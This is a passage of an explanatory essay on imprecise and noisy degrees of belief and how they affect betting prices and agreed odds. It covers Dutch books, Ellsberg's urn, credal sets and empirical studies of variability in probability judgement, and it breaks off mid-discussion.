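# Imprecise and noisy degrees of belief: effects on prices and agreed odds in two-outcome bets

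## What is a degree of belief, and how does a bet put a price on it?

A degree of belief, or credence, is how strongly a person believes a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. A credence of 1 means certainty that the claim is true, 0 means certainty that it is false, and 0.5 means the person thinks it equally likely to be true or false. Philosophers, statisticians and economists use credences to describe how people reason and choose under uncertainty. On the standard Bayesian view, a rational person has one exact credence for each claim, and these credences obey the rules of probability. According to a long tradition, an observer can infer them from the prices at which the person would bet.

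Contrary to the standard view, a person may have more than one probability for the same claim. An imprecise credence is a set of probabilities that a person holds at one time, typically because the evidence supports only a range. A noisy probability is an exact number that changes each time the person judges the same evidence. Both make it harder to infer a belief from a price and affect the odds at which two people will bet. We start with the simple case, where each bettor has one number.

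### Tickets, prices and odds

The simplest bet is a ticket that pays 1 dollar if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. Economists call it a binary option. Suppose Bob and a friend are at a football match and the claim is that the home team will win. The buyer of the ticket, or backer, wins the bet if the home team wins. The seller, or bookmaker, keeps the price of the ticket but has to pay the buyer 1 dollar if the home team wins, so one side's gain is the other side's loss.

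At a price of 0.40 dollars, the buyer makes 0.60 on a home win and loses 0.40 otherwise. Bookmakers usually quote odds instead. Decimal odds are the total that comes back for each dollar staked if the bet wins, with the stake itself included. One dollar buys 2.5 tickets at 0.40 each, so the odds are 2.5, and in general the odds are 1 divided by the ticket price. A buyer who stakes 1 dollar at odds of 2.5 gets 2.50 back on a home win, which is a profit of 1.50, and otherwise loses the dollar. (In the philosophical literature "stake" often means the whole prize, and the ratio of price to prize is the "betting quotient" or "betting rate". Among bettors the stake is just what the buyer puts up.)

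| Ticket price | Decimal odds | Buyer's profit on a 1 dollar stake, if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.30 | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.40 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

A ten-cent error in the price changes the odds more when the price is too low than when it is too high. If the price drops from 0.40 to 0.30, the odds rise by 0.83, but if it rises from 0.40 to 0.50, they fall by only 0.50.

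Whether a bet is worth taking depends on its expected gain, the average of the possible gains and losses, each weighted by its probability. A buyer whose credence is p, and who pays q for a ticket, expects to gain p − q on it. Per dollar staked, that comes to p/q − 1. Nash (2018), in *Fair Odds for Noisy Probabilities*, where Bob and the match come from, writes the same quantity in terms of odds:

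- buyer's expected gain per dollar staked = (odds − 1) × p − (1 − p)
- seller's expected gain on the same bet = (1 − s) − (odds − 1) × s

where s is the seller's credence in the claim. Bob gives the home team a probability of 0.30, his friend gives it 0.50, and they settle on a price of 0.40. The friend buys and expects 1.50 × 0.50 − 0.50, or 25 cents. Bob sells and expects 0.70 − 1.50 × 0.30, which is also 25 cents. The two figures match because 0.40 lies halfway between the two credences. Both men expect to come out ahead on the same dollar, and at most one of them can be right about that. Had they both started from 0.40, each would have expected to break even.

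Calculating with credences requires only two rules. First, if two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. If a home win has probability 0.40 and a draw has probability 0.25, the probability that the home team avoids defeat is 0.65. Second, the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1, so the probability that the home team does not win is 0.60.

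The second rule has a counterpart in tickets. Someone who holds one ticket on a home win and another against it will collect exactly 1 dollar. Selling a ticket on a claim is therefore equivalent to buying a ticket on its negation. For example, a person who sells a ticket on a claim for 0.40 gains 0.40 if the claim is false and loses 0.60 if it is true, as does a person who buys a ticket on its negation for 0.60.

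### One price for both sides

It is not obvious what a credence of 0.40 measures, because conviction is partly a feeling and feelings have no units. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this problem to measuring mass. Heavier things push down the pan of a balance, and once people have agreed on a standard kilogram, they can say that a lump of iron has a mass of 2 kilograms if it balances two of those. For credences, the ticket takes the place of the standard kilogram. A person would rather buy the ticket at a low price and sell it at a high price, and at some price in between she does not mind which side she takes. On the betting interpretation, that price is her credence.

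The price matches the credence because a person with credence 0.40 expects to profit by buying the bet at any price below 0.40 and by selling it at any price above 0.40. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek explicitly states the key assumption that the highest price at which she would buy equals the lowest at which she would sell.

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti founded the idea. In a 1926 essay, Ramsey called the offer of a bet the "old-established way of measuring a person's belief" and thought it fundamentally sound, though inexact. De Finetti based his account of probability on it in *La prévision* (1937). A bet could measure a belief without defining it, just as a thermometer measures temperature without defining it. In *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) find that Ramsey arguably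 treated bets as a way to measure belief, while de Finetti wavered between the two views.

### A bet that loses whatever happens

If credences are prices, a person whose credences break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that together are certain to lose her money. Such a set is called a Dutch book. Suppose she believes to degree 0.60 that it is raining and also to degree 0.60 that it is not. She will pay 0.60 for a ticket on rain and 0.60 for a ticket against it, or 1.20 in total. Exactly one of the tickets will pay, so she gets 1 dollar back and loses 0.20 whatever the weather. If both credences are 0.40 instead, she will sell both tickets for a total of 0.80 and then have to pay out 1 dollar, so she again loses 0.20.

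The rule for exclusive claims works the same way. In the textbook's example, a person has credence 0.40 in one claim and 0.20 in another that excludes it, but only 0.50 in the claim that one or the other is true. She will buy tickets on the first two claims for $0.60 in total and sell a ticket on the third for $0.50. She must pay the buyer of that ticket whatever she collects on the two she bought, so she loses $0.10 whichever claims are true.

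The Dutch book theorem generalises these cases. If a person's prices violate the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss. The rules include addition, a minimum price of 0, and a price of exactly 1 for a bet on a logical certainty.

This theorem alone does not rule out that people who obey the rules are just as vulnerable. Hájek compares it to the observation that everyone who breaks some rule will eventually die, which is no reason to keep the rule, since everyone who keeps it will die too. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse theorem, that if a person's prices obey the rules, no set of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss. A person with proper probabilities accepts only bets whose expected gain, by her own probabilities, is zero or more. The expected gain on a set of bets is the sum of the expected gains on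 each bet, so it too is zero or more. A set that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected gain, so she never accepts one.

Both theorems are about prices, so a conclusion about rational belief needs further argument. Someone with a credence of 0.60 in each of the two outcomes can avoid the loss by refusing to bet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, or by never meeting a clever bookmaker. A more persuasive reading, which goes back to Ramsey, treats the loss as a symptom of inconsistent valuations. The two tickets together are worth $1, but she values them at a total of $1.20 when they are offered separately. Her choices therefore depend on how the tickets are offered, which is a fault in her valuations even if no one exploits it. This reading still assumes the package principle, which says that two tickets together are worth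 the sum of their separate values, and not everyone accepts that principle.

### Where price and belief come apart

The calculations above treat every dollar as worth the same, but people seldom value money that way. In the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the value of wealth grows with its logarithm, so that doubling one's money adds the same value at any level of wealth. In an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a person owns 1 unit of money, has a credence of 0.5 in rain, and can buy a ticket for 0.40 that pays 1 if it rains. Her expected gain is 0.10. But the bet would leave her with either 1.60 or 0.60, whose logarithms are about 0.47 and −0.51. Their average is slightly below zero, the logarithm of her current wealth, so she should turn the bet down.

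Extending the calculation gives her a maximum buying price of about 0.38 for the ticket and a minimum selling price of about 0.62. These prices are far apart even though her belief is exact, so a gap between buying and selling prices does not by itself prove that a person lacks an exact credence.

The usual remedy is to keep the bets small. For someone who owns 1,000 dollars, the same calculation puts both prices within a fiftieth of a cent of 0.50, so treating the value of money as linear introduces almost no error. However, Ramsey noticed that people can't be bothered with very small bets. Nash assumes that bettors value money linearly, that neither has the market power to dictate the price, and that each bets only when the expected gain is not negative.

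The other simplification is that betting doesn't affect the outcome or the bettor's opinion of it. A person may be confident of falling asleep tonight, but with money riding on it she might lie awake trying. The offer itself may also carry information. If a stranger at the match is keen to sell tickets on a home win, he may have heard bad news about the home goalkeeper. Rabinowicz and Eriksson point out that if an offer to sell lowers a person's credence and an offer to buy raises it, there may be no price at which she is willing both to buy and to sell, so she has no betting rate. They conclude that credences cannot be betting rates. They also doubt the milder view that bets measure credences within limits, as a thermometer measures temperature over a certain range, because an offer can carry information about practically any claim.

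This objection to the definition seems decisive. It is a weaker objection to using bets to measure degrees of belief, at least when the bettors are two spectators who have the same information and cannot affect the match. In that case, a price is still a fair guide to what someone thinks, provided their degree of belief is a definite number.

De Finetti knew this was a large proviso. *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011) quotes an early essay in which he says that he replaces his own "vague, elusive mood" with that of a fictitious agent who can grade his beliefs without hesitation. In 1962, in a reply to Cedric Smith, he and the statistician Leonard Savage conceded that no real person is willing to take all the bets that the theory demands. Smith had proposed letting people name one price for buying and a higher one for selling, and decline to bet at prices in between.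 De Finetti thought the single price was worth keeping as an idealisation, much as physicists suppose that a length has an exact value which their instruments only approximate.

The comparison with length is easier to accept for some beliefs than for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) asks how confident one should be that the world's average surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone might answer 0.75, but it is hard to think of any evidence that would favor 0.75 over 0.75001. Bob may have a different difficulty. He can always name a number for the home team, but he might name another if he weighed the same evidence again. A bookmaker who insists on a single price will get one from either kind of person, but it is unclear what that price measures if the person has no single number.

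## In what senses can one person have several degrees of belief?

Suppose a friend asks Bob for the probability of a home win and Bob answers "somewhere between 0.25 and 0.40". He may mean that the news about the teams doesn't support a narrower range, so his belief is itself a range. He may know that his answer varies from one occasion to the next. He may have an exact credence that he cannot identify by introspection. Or he may be unsure which of several probabilities is correct and give each some weight. His answer is consistent with all four possibilities, but they affect a bet differently, and some are easier to detect in experiments than others.

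### Ranges, hidden numbers and averages

An urn example that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961 shows how a degree of belief can be a range. The urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a red marble is 1/3, but the evidence shows only that the probability of drawing a blue one is between 0 and 2/3. A person with an imprecise credence adopts that whole range. Philosophers represent her belief state by a credal set, a set of probability functions that each assign one exact probability to every claim. Her lower and upper probabilities for blue are the smallest and largest probabilities that these functions assign to it.

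The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact opinions. The committee's opinions contain more information than the range does. For example, a member who gives blue a probability of 0.50 gives yellow about 0.17, and one who gives blue 0.10 gives yellow about 0.57, but every member gives "blue or yellow" a probability of 2/3.

The philosopher Isaac Levi insisted on distinguishing an imprecise credence from an exact one that the person cannot identify by introspection. *Vague Credence* (Lyon, 2015) explains the distinction by comparing a marble with a cloud. If a balance gives a marble's mass as 5 grams, plus or minus a tenth of a gram, the uncertainty comes from the balance, because the marble has an exact mass. A cloud has no definite edge, so even a perfect instrument could not find one exact number for its mass. A hidden exact credence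 is like the marble's mass, and an imprecise credence is like the cloud's. Someone who has five seconds to say how confident she is that 1,000 tosses of a fair coin will land heads 425 times might answer "less than 1 percent" because she has no time to do better. Whether she already has an exact credence at that moment depends on what one takes a credence to be. More time or better introspection could turn her rough answer into a number, whereas introspection on a credence that really is a range would only find the range.

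Levi called the hidden number "imprecise" and the range "indeterminate", but many later authors, following Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, use "imprecise" for the range as well, and that is now its usual sense. Lyon notes that the two conditions can occur together, when a person has only poor access to a belief that is itself a range. Lyon also thinks that even a range is too precise. If Bob cannot say why 0.30 is better than 0.31, he probably cannot say why his range should stop at 0.40 and not 0.41. The urn is unusual because the evidence fixes both ends of the range. Lyon therefore treats a credal set as a useful but imperfect model of a vague state of mind. Mahtani (2019), in *Vagueness and imprecise credence*, locates the vagueness in the word "credence" rather than in the state of mind.

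Ellsberg's urn also provides a way to tell a range from a hidden number. Offered a ticket on red or a ticket on blue, many people choose red. Offered a ticket on "red or yellow" or one on "blue or yellow", many of the same people choose "blue or yellow", which they know has a probability of 2/3. Choosing red over blue makes sense only if blue has a probability below 1/3. Choosing "blue or yellow" makes sense only if yellow is also below 1/3, and in that case blue must be above it. No exact probability fits both choices. The philosopher Katie Steele pointed out in 2007 that a hidden credence therefore cannot make them rational. If the person had an exact number for blue, whether or not she could read it, rational choices would follow that number. (Some experiments find the pattern less common than its fame suggests.)

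Now suppose that she gives each possible number of blue marbles, from 0 to 60, the same weight. She has a probability distribution over probabilities, often called a second-order probability. It looks like a richer state than a single number, but for a single bet it reduces to one. The 61 possibilities exclude each other, so the addition rule applies:

probability of blue = (1/61) × (0/90) + (1/61) × (1/90) + … + (1/61) × (60/90) = 1/3

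Any other set of weights would also produce one number, the weighted average. Hers is 1/3, so she should pay the same for a ticket on blue as someone who has counted the marbles and found exactly 30 of each colour. Their probabilities differ only after they learn something more. If somebody draws a blue marble and puts it back, the person who counted stays at 1/3, while the other gives more weight to the urns with more blue marbles and raises her probability to about 0.45. A credal set has no weights, so it has no such average.

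### Numbers that vary from one judgement to the next

A noisy probability, which might come out at 0.30 on one occasion and 0.36 on the next, can be hard to distinguish from an imprecise credence by looking only at a person's answers. *The Dispositional Account of Credence* asks how confident you are that a neighbour has at least one tin of sardines in her cupboard. Pressed for a number, you would pick one more or less on a whim. You might say 0.4, and in a situation just like it, with the same evidence and no lapse of reason, you might have said 0.6. The paper proposes defining your belief state by all the numbers you would give in such situations. Rationality requires consistency only within a single situation, where you could not give 0.4 to sardines and 0.5 to no sardines. On this account, someone with an imprecise credence should give varying numbers when pressed. Someone with a noisy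 probability also gives varying numbers, but she believes each one when she gives it.

Nash uses findings about how the brain makes decisions to argue that degrees of belief are noisy. Some neurons fire at a rate that reflects the strength of the evidence for one alternative. Others, further along the pathway, change their firing rate as if adding up that evidence. Decisions take longer when the evidence is weak, which suggests that the brain waits for a running total to reach a threshold. Sequential analysis, a mathematical procedure that Alan Turing and Abraham Wald independently invented during the Second World War, works in much the same way.

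The running total in sequential analysis is the weight of evidence. Turing measured it in bans. One ban in favour of a claim multiplies by ten the ratio of the probability that it is true to the probability that it is false. For someone who starts undecided, that ratio is 1, and after W bans it is 10 to the power W. Converting the ratio back into a probability gives a logistic, or S-shaped, curve:

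probability = 1 / (1 + 10^−W)

| Weight of evidence (bans) | Probability | Probability if the total is 0.2 too low | Probability if the total is 0.2 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With exact arithmetic, the same evidence always leads to the same probability, whatever order it arrives in. But people often choose differently when they see the same evidence again. Nash infers that noise enters between the evidence and the neurons' record of it, so the same evidence produces a distribution of probabilities. He adds that even a noiseless procedure could give varying answers if time ran out, because the order of the evidence would determine how much of it a person had considered by then.

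*Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures* describes a model along these lines, in which each piece of evidence adds its own random error to the total. If the errors are independent and each has variance σ², the total error after n pieces of evidence has variance nσ², so its typical size grows with the square root of n. When the evidence keeps favoring the same outcome, its total grows in proportion to n, so a long enough run of it outweighs the error.

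The effect of noise also depends on the shape of the curve. An error of 0.2 bans moves a probability of 0.50 by 0.11 but hardly moves a probability of 0.99. Noise that is symmetrical in the evidence also pulls probabilities slightly towards the middle. At one ban, the correct probability is 0.91, but errors of 0.2 bans in either direction give probabilities that average 0.90. Nash assumes that the noisy probabilities are unbiased, meaning that they average out to the true frequency. That assumption is convenient for his model of betting, but it does not follow from the neuroscience.

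The neural evidence is also far removed from judging a football match, since much of it concerns perceptual choices, such as which way a field of dots is moving. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* reports that single-neuron recordings and human brain imaging support noisy accumulation, but *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* says that neuronal noise may be too small to explain how much people's decisions vary. Imperfect calculation may magnify that noise. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise in Cognition*, describe an experiment that supports a role for calculation. Participants combined several visual cues to work out the correct response, and the researchers later repeated exactly the same trials. A bad rule would produce the same mistake both times, whereas noise might not. Randomness in the inference itself accounted for two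 thirds of the noise in behaviour.

### Asking the same person twice

The behavioural evidence is more direct. In the studies of gambles that Sanborn and colleagues review, people choosing between two options of similar expected value reversed their preference about 25% of the time when they saw the same pair again. Part of this inconsistency came from a drift towards safer options over repeated choices, but more than 14% of the repeated choices were inconsistent even after allowing for that drift. Carelessness explains little of the inconsistency, because when one gamble was plainly better, people contradicted themselves in only 2.4% of cases in one study and 5.5% in another.

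Some apparent noise is systematic. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* reports that people who played identical games twice made some choices inconsistently, but that part of their unexplained behaviour recurred when they played the same game again. An experimenter who asks each question only once would mistake that part for randomness.

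Estimates reveal more than choices, because they show how far apart two answers are. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions with percentages as answers, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked, without warning, for a second and different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess alone. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with a plan that they had registered in advance, and found the same effect. These are their mean squared errors, in squared percentage points:

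| When the second guess came | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Three weeks later | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

The average of the two guesses had 8% less error than the first guess in the immediate group and 10% less in the delayed group. The typical gap between the guesses can be calculated from the errors, because the error of the average is lower than the mean of the two separate errors by a quarter of the squared gap. The gap was about 16 percentage points in the immediate group and 19 in the group that waited three weeks.

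The instructions produced some of that gap, since they demanded a different answer, but they do not explain the gain in accuracy from averaging. If people had added an arbitrary amount to their first guess, the average would have been worse than the first guess. The second guess must have avoided some of the first one's error, as it would if each answer were a fresh draw from what the person knows. It is less clear whether waiting helps. After three weeks, Vul and Pashler found a larger gain over the first guess, while Steegen and colleagues found a larger gain only over the second.

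Noise also depends on skill. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, briefly showed people a set of 50 to 100 asterisks and asked how many there were. Averaging a novice's repeated answers gave a more accurate estimate. After 12 practice trials with feedback, people gave nearly the same answer each time, and averaging no longer helped. If the same is true of football, an experienced bookmaker's degrees of belief may be much less noisy than Bob's.

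Percentages of airports are quantities, but a bettor needs probabilities. *Variance and accuracy in probability estimation from samples* (2020) observes that theories that attribute biases in probability judgement to random variation have usually assumed that there is enough of it. Sundh, Zhu and colleagues measured this variation in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, using four experiments with 323 people in total. Two of the experiments came from *The Bayesian Sampler*, by Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020). In three experiments, participants gave the probability of various kinds of weather on a random day in England. In the fourth, they judged future events such as an early general election. Each question came up three times.

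The curves that Sundh and colleagues fitted imply that when a person's answers to a question average 0.50, their standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from that average) is between 0.17 and 0.26. For answers that average 0.90, it is between 0.07 and 0.09. The participants were mostly students at one British university, so the exact figures may not carry over to other people. Bob's probability and his friend's were 0.20 apart. If both men would give the same answer on average, with a standard deviation of 0.17 and errors that follow a bell curve, their two numbers would still differ by 0.20 or more about two times in five. They could easily end up on opposite sides of a bet without any lasting difference of opinion.

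People might repeat an answer because they remember it, which would hide some of the noise. To avoid this, *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments* put the same logical problem into different stories, and asked sometimes for the probability that something was present and sometimes for the probability that it was absent. The same person's judgements still varied substantially when they should have agreed.

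### What noise does to the average answer

Sundh and colleagues attribute the variation to small mental samples. Someone who wonders how often it rains may recall a few days and count the wet ones. If she recalls N days, and each is wet with probability p, the proportion of wet days has variance p(1 − p)/N. The variance is largest when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1, which matches the arch in the data. The fitted values of N are between about 3 and 7.

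People's average probabilities tend to be too close to 0.5. Small samples alone would not cause this, since they leave the average correct. There are two competing explanations. Costello and Watts propose that people sometimes misread a memory, so that a wet day counts as dry or the reverse. If this happens with probability d, the average judgement of a true probability p is (1 − 2d)p + d. With d at 0.1, a true 0.90 becomes 0.82 and a true 0.10 becomes 0.18. Zhu and colleagues propose that people count correctly but then make a sensible correction for the small sample. For example, if someone treats all proportions of red balls in an urn as equally likely and then draws one red ball, her best estimate of the proportion is 2/3, not 1.

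The two theories predict the same averages for simple claims but different variances. In all four experiments, the variances fitted the theory in which a correction is made after the count, though misread memories may still contribute. Both theories imply that noisy probabilities are biased.

*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) uses noise to explain why experiments found people underconfident when claims were grouped by their objective probability, but often overconfident when claims were grouped by the probability people stated. Accurate judgement with random error added can produce both results. Suppose that half of all claims come true 60% of the time and the other half 80% of the time. Each of a person's judgements is equally likely to be correct, 0.20 too low or 0.20 too high, so the errors cancel out for each kind of claim and her judgements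 are unbiased. But when she says 1.00, the claim comes true only 80% of the time, and when she says 0.40, it comes true 60% of the time. Her stated probabilities are therefore not calibrated, because they do not match how often the claims given the same number come true.

People may not notice how noisy their judgments are. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments in which observers judged the average tilt of a set of striped patches. The researchers concluded that people allow for noise in their senses but overlook the noise that arises when they combine pieces of information. If that holds for probabilities too, Bob's "between 0.25 and 0.40" could be much narrower than the spread of his answers.

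### Why human inconsistency does not settle the matter

Defenders of exact credences can say that Bob's evidence might support one probability even if noise makes him keep missing it, just as a long column of figures has one total even if a person who adds it up twice gets two. Sanborn and colleagues suggest that randomness is useful because it lets a brain with limited resources explore possibilities that it could not work through exactly. In their account, the brain still approximates ordinary probability theory.

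The philosopher Mark Kaplan argued in 1983 that exactness "imposes the wrong regulative ideal", because a person with an exact probability for every hypothesis is not "giving evidence its due". His objection does not depend on human limitations, since he accepted that exactness could be a worthwhile ideal even if it were beyond our powers. On this view, even a perfect reasoner with unlimited time and complete access to her own mind would have an exact credence for the red marble but not for the blue one.

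Experiments on repeated judgement cannot decide between these positions, since both are compatible with real people being noisy. The experiments do suggest that Bob can reduce his noise by judging the match again on another day and averaging the results. The same method would not help with the marbles, because rethinking provides no new information about how many are blue.

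## Why might good reasoning call for an imprecise credence?

Rethinking cannot narrow a range that comes from the evidence itself. Such ranges also arise outside urn examples. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, compares three cases. Someone has tossed a biased coin thousands of times and 83% of the tosses have landed heads, so her credence in heads on the next toss should be very close to 0.83. She knows almost nothing about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but her credence should clearly be close to 0.50. Then a stranger in the street starts pulling things out of a bag. First comes an ordinary tube of toothpaste, then a living jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste made for travelling. She has no statistics about such bags and no obvious symmetry to rely on, so 0.18, 0.54 and 0.91 all seem hard to defend as her credence that the next object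 will be toothpaste. A range such as 0.10 to 0.80 looks more sensible. Elga eventually rejects that answer, because a person with such a range may refuse two bets that together guarantee a gain.

### Evidence that supports no single number

The argument from the bag assumes that the evidence does not support any single probability of toothpaste over its neighbours, and that a rational credence reflects what the evidence supports and nothing more. A credence of exactly 0.54 would go beyond the evidence, which does not favour 0.54 over 0.53. A credal set avoids this by containing every probability compatible with the evidence.

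Several philosophers and statisticians have argued that good reasoning can call for an imprecise credence. James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Scott Sturgeon holds that an attitude should match its evidence in character, so fuzzy evidence warrants at best a fuzzy attitude, and he thinks most evidence is fuzzy. Peter Walley regards a lack of evidence as the most important source of imprecision. Isaac Levi wrote in 1985 that a person may decline to give a number out of "a very clear and cool judgement" that any number would be arbitrary, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* records. Mark Kaplan adds that if someone makes you name a number and you say 0.8, saying it does not give you a reason for 0.8; a faster computer would not give you one either.

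Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson use a digital clock as an analogy. If the clock shows 4:03 and is your only source of information about the time, you are not justified in believing that it is 4:03 and 36 seconds.

Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, replies that an exact credence describes the person who has it, not the contents of the bag. Someone who believes that it is 4:03 and 36 seconds has an unfounded belief about the time. But someone with a credence of 0.54 in toothpaste need not believe that 54% of the things in the bag are toothpaste, or even that her evidence supports 0.54. The number describes how far she relies on the claim when she reasons and bets, much as a blood pressure reading describes her body.

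Carr holds that unspecific evidence calls for uncertainty about what it supports. A person can have a credence of 0.54 in toothpaste and also think it quite likely that another number would be more rational. Carr deliberately does not say which number is right for the bag, because on this view one should be unsure. If offered a bet, the person acts on her credence of 0.54, and she may never know whether that was rational.

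This reply is compatible with the view that the evidence does not determine a single number. In Carr's example, I promise to pay you £100 if you wear neon yellow trousers to your lecture, and you turn up in trousers that are a borderline case of neon yellow. It may be indeterminate whether I owe you the money, but it does not follow that I have a duty to pay you in some indeterminate way, such as by hiding £100 somewhere near you. Similarly, it may be indeterminate which exact credence is rational, but it does not follow that an indeterminate credence is rational.

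### The edges of the range

Ranges have a similar problem. If nothing in the evidence favours a credence of 0.54 over 0.53, it is hard to see what could favour a range that stops at 0.80 over one that stops at 0.80001. Carr considers three possible responses.

A defender of ranges could say that both are permissible. But then several exact credences might be permissible too, which undermines the complaint that each is arbitrary. The defender would also need a boundary between permissible and impermissible ranges, which raises the same question.

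Another option is to use the whole range from 0 to 1 whenever the objective chance is unknown. This avoids arbitrary endpoints, but people hardly ever know objective chances; Carr, for example, reports never having seen a perfectly fair coin. Nearly all uncertain credences would then run from 0 to 1, although people can surely be more confident of some claims than of others without knowing any chances.

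The most natural option is to give some probabilities more weight than others, with the weights gradually shrinking towards the ends of the range. Carr asks what these weights represent. If they represent how well each probability fits the evidence, a rational person already has credences about that, and the weighted set seems to amount to an exact credence. Similarly, any set of weights over the 61 possible urns averaged out to a single probability of blue.

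One could instead leave the set unweighted and move up a level, to a set of sets of probabilities, but those would have edges too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds to this regress by saying that a model of belief needs only as much structure as its purpose requires. In the same way, a calculation of a cannonball's path can ignore the moon, while a calculation of the tides has to include the moon but can still ignore Venus.

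I think that is the right kind of answer, but it works only if a set of probabilities does something that exact credences, including credences about what the evidence supports, cannot do. The bag example doesn't show that it does.

### Weight and balance of evidence

One possible reason is that an imprecise credence can show how much evidence a person has. John Maynard Keynes noticed in 1921 that new evidence can raise or lower a probability, but that "something seems to have increased in either case". He called this quantity the weight of the argument. (Turing used "weight of evidence" differently, to mean how strongly the evidence favours one side.) Joyce distinguishes weight, or how much evidence there is, from balance, or which way it points.

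An exact credence of 0.50 in heads is natural both for a coin you know is fair and for a coin of unknown bias, because the evidence is balanced in both cases. But you know the first coin's chance of heads and nothing about the second's. A credal set can record this difference by containing only 0.50 for the fair coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the other.

Bettors face the same situation. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin described three tennis matches in 1982. In one, you know the players are evenly matched. In another, you have never heard of either player. In the last, you have heard that one player is much better but not which one. You might give the player who serves first a 0.50 probability of winning in every match, although a rout would surprise you only in the match where you know the players are evenly matched.

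Defenders of exact credences reply that the difference lies in resilience, which is how little a probability would change with new evidence. Suppose you start by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, your probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession.

| What you know about the coin | Probability of heads now | After one more toss, a head | After three more tosses, all heads |
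|---|---|---|---|
| It is certainly fair | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses | 0.50 | 0.505 | 0.514 |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The three belief states give the same probability for the next toss but would change differently after further tosses. So exact credences do reflect the weight of evidence, through the probabilities a person would adopt after learning more.

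Precise credences may even record the weight of evidence better than ranges do. Suppose two equally reliable witnesses disagree about whether a coin favours heads or tails. You now have more evidence, but the range may be wide because the evidence conflicts, so its width is a poor measure of how much evidence you have. A range from 0 to 1 also leaves out how confident you are in each possible bias, which Carr counts as a loss of information.

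Joyce objects that treating all biases as equally likely assumes too much. It implies that in 100 tosses of the unknown coin, every number of heads from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The probability of fewer than 17 heads is then 17/101, or about 0.1683, just above the 0.1667 probability of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce questions whether you know enough to conclude that putting 100 dollars on the die instead would be a clear mistake. Carr agrees that you don't, but replies that you can assign 17/101 and still doubt that your evidence justifies it, in which case you should also doubt that betting on the die would be a mistake. That seems a fair answer to the charge of dogmatism, though a person who acts on her exact credences would still bet on fewer than 17 heads.

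Resilience does not explain why many people would rather bet on the fair coin than on the unknown one. For someone with exact credences of 0.50, a ticket on either coin is worth 50 cents, and resilience does not affect the expected gain from a single bet. A new rule could add a bonus for resilience but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, that would depart from the standard theory as much as credal sets do. Whether the standard theory needs fixing depends on whether the preference for the fair coin is reasonable.

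### The inequalities in Ellsberg's urn

In Ellsberg's urn, that preference conflicts with exact credences. People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but a bet on "blue or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, the first choice requires r > b and the second requires b + y > r + y, which reduces to b > r, so the two choices contradict each other however many marbles are red.

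A credal set containing every possible mixture of blue and yellow gives these values:

| Ticket | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A cautious person who compares tickets by their lower probabilities will choose red and then "blue or yellow", as many people do. These choices depend on the decision rule as well as the credal set, because the ranges overlap and a bolder rule would give different choices. The argument for imprecise credences is that the choices are reasonable, and that a credal set with a suitable rule can justify them while no exact credence can.

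Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein (whose 2009 paper the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises) explain the choices differently. In ordinary life, someone who offers you a bet often has an advantage over you, so people develop a habit of assuming that the odds can be manipulated. If someone offers you a ticket on blue, you might suspect that they put in few blue marbles and lower your probability of blue to 1/6. Red, at 1/3, is then the better ticket. If they offer you "red or yellow", you might suspect that there are few yellow marbles and lower your probability of yellow to 1/6. "Red or yellow" then has a probability of 1/2, so you prefer "blue or yellow" at 2/3. You have an exact probability each time, but it changes with the offer.

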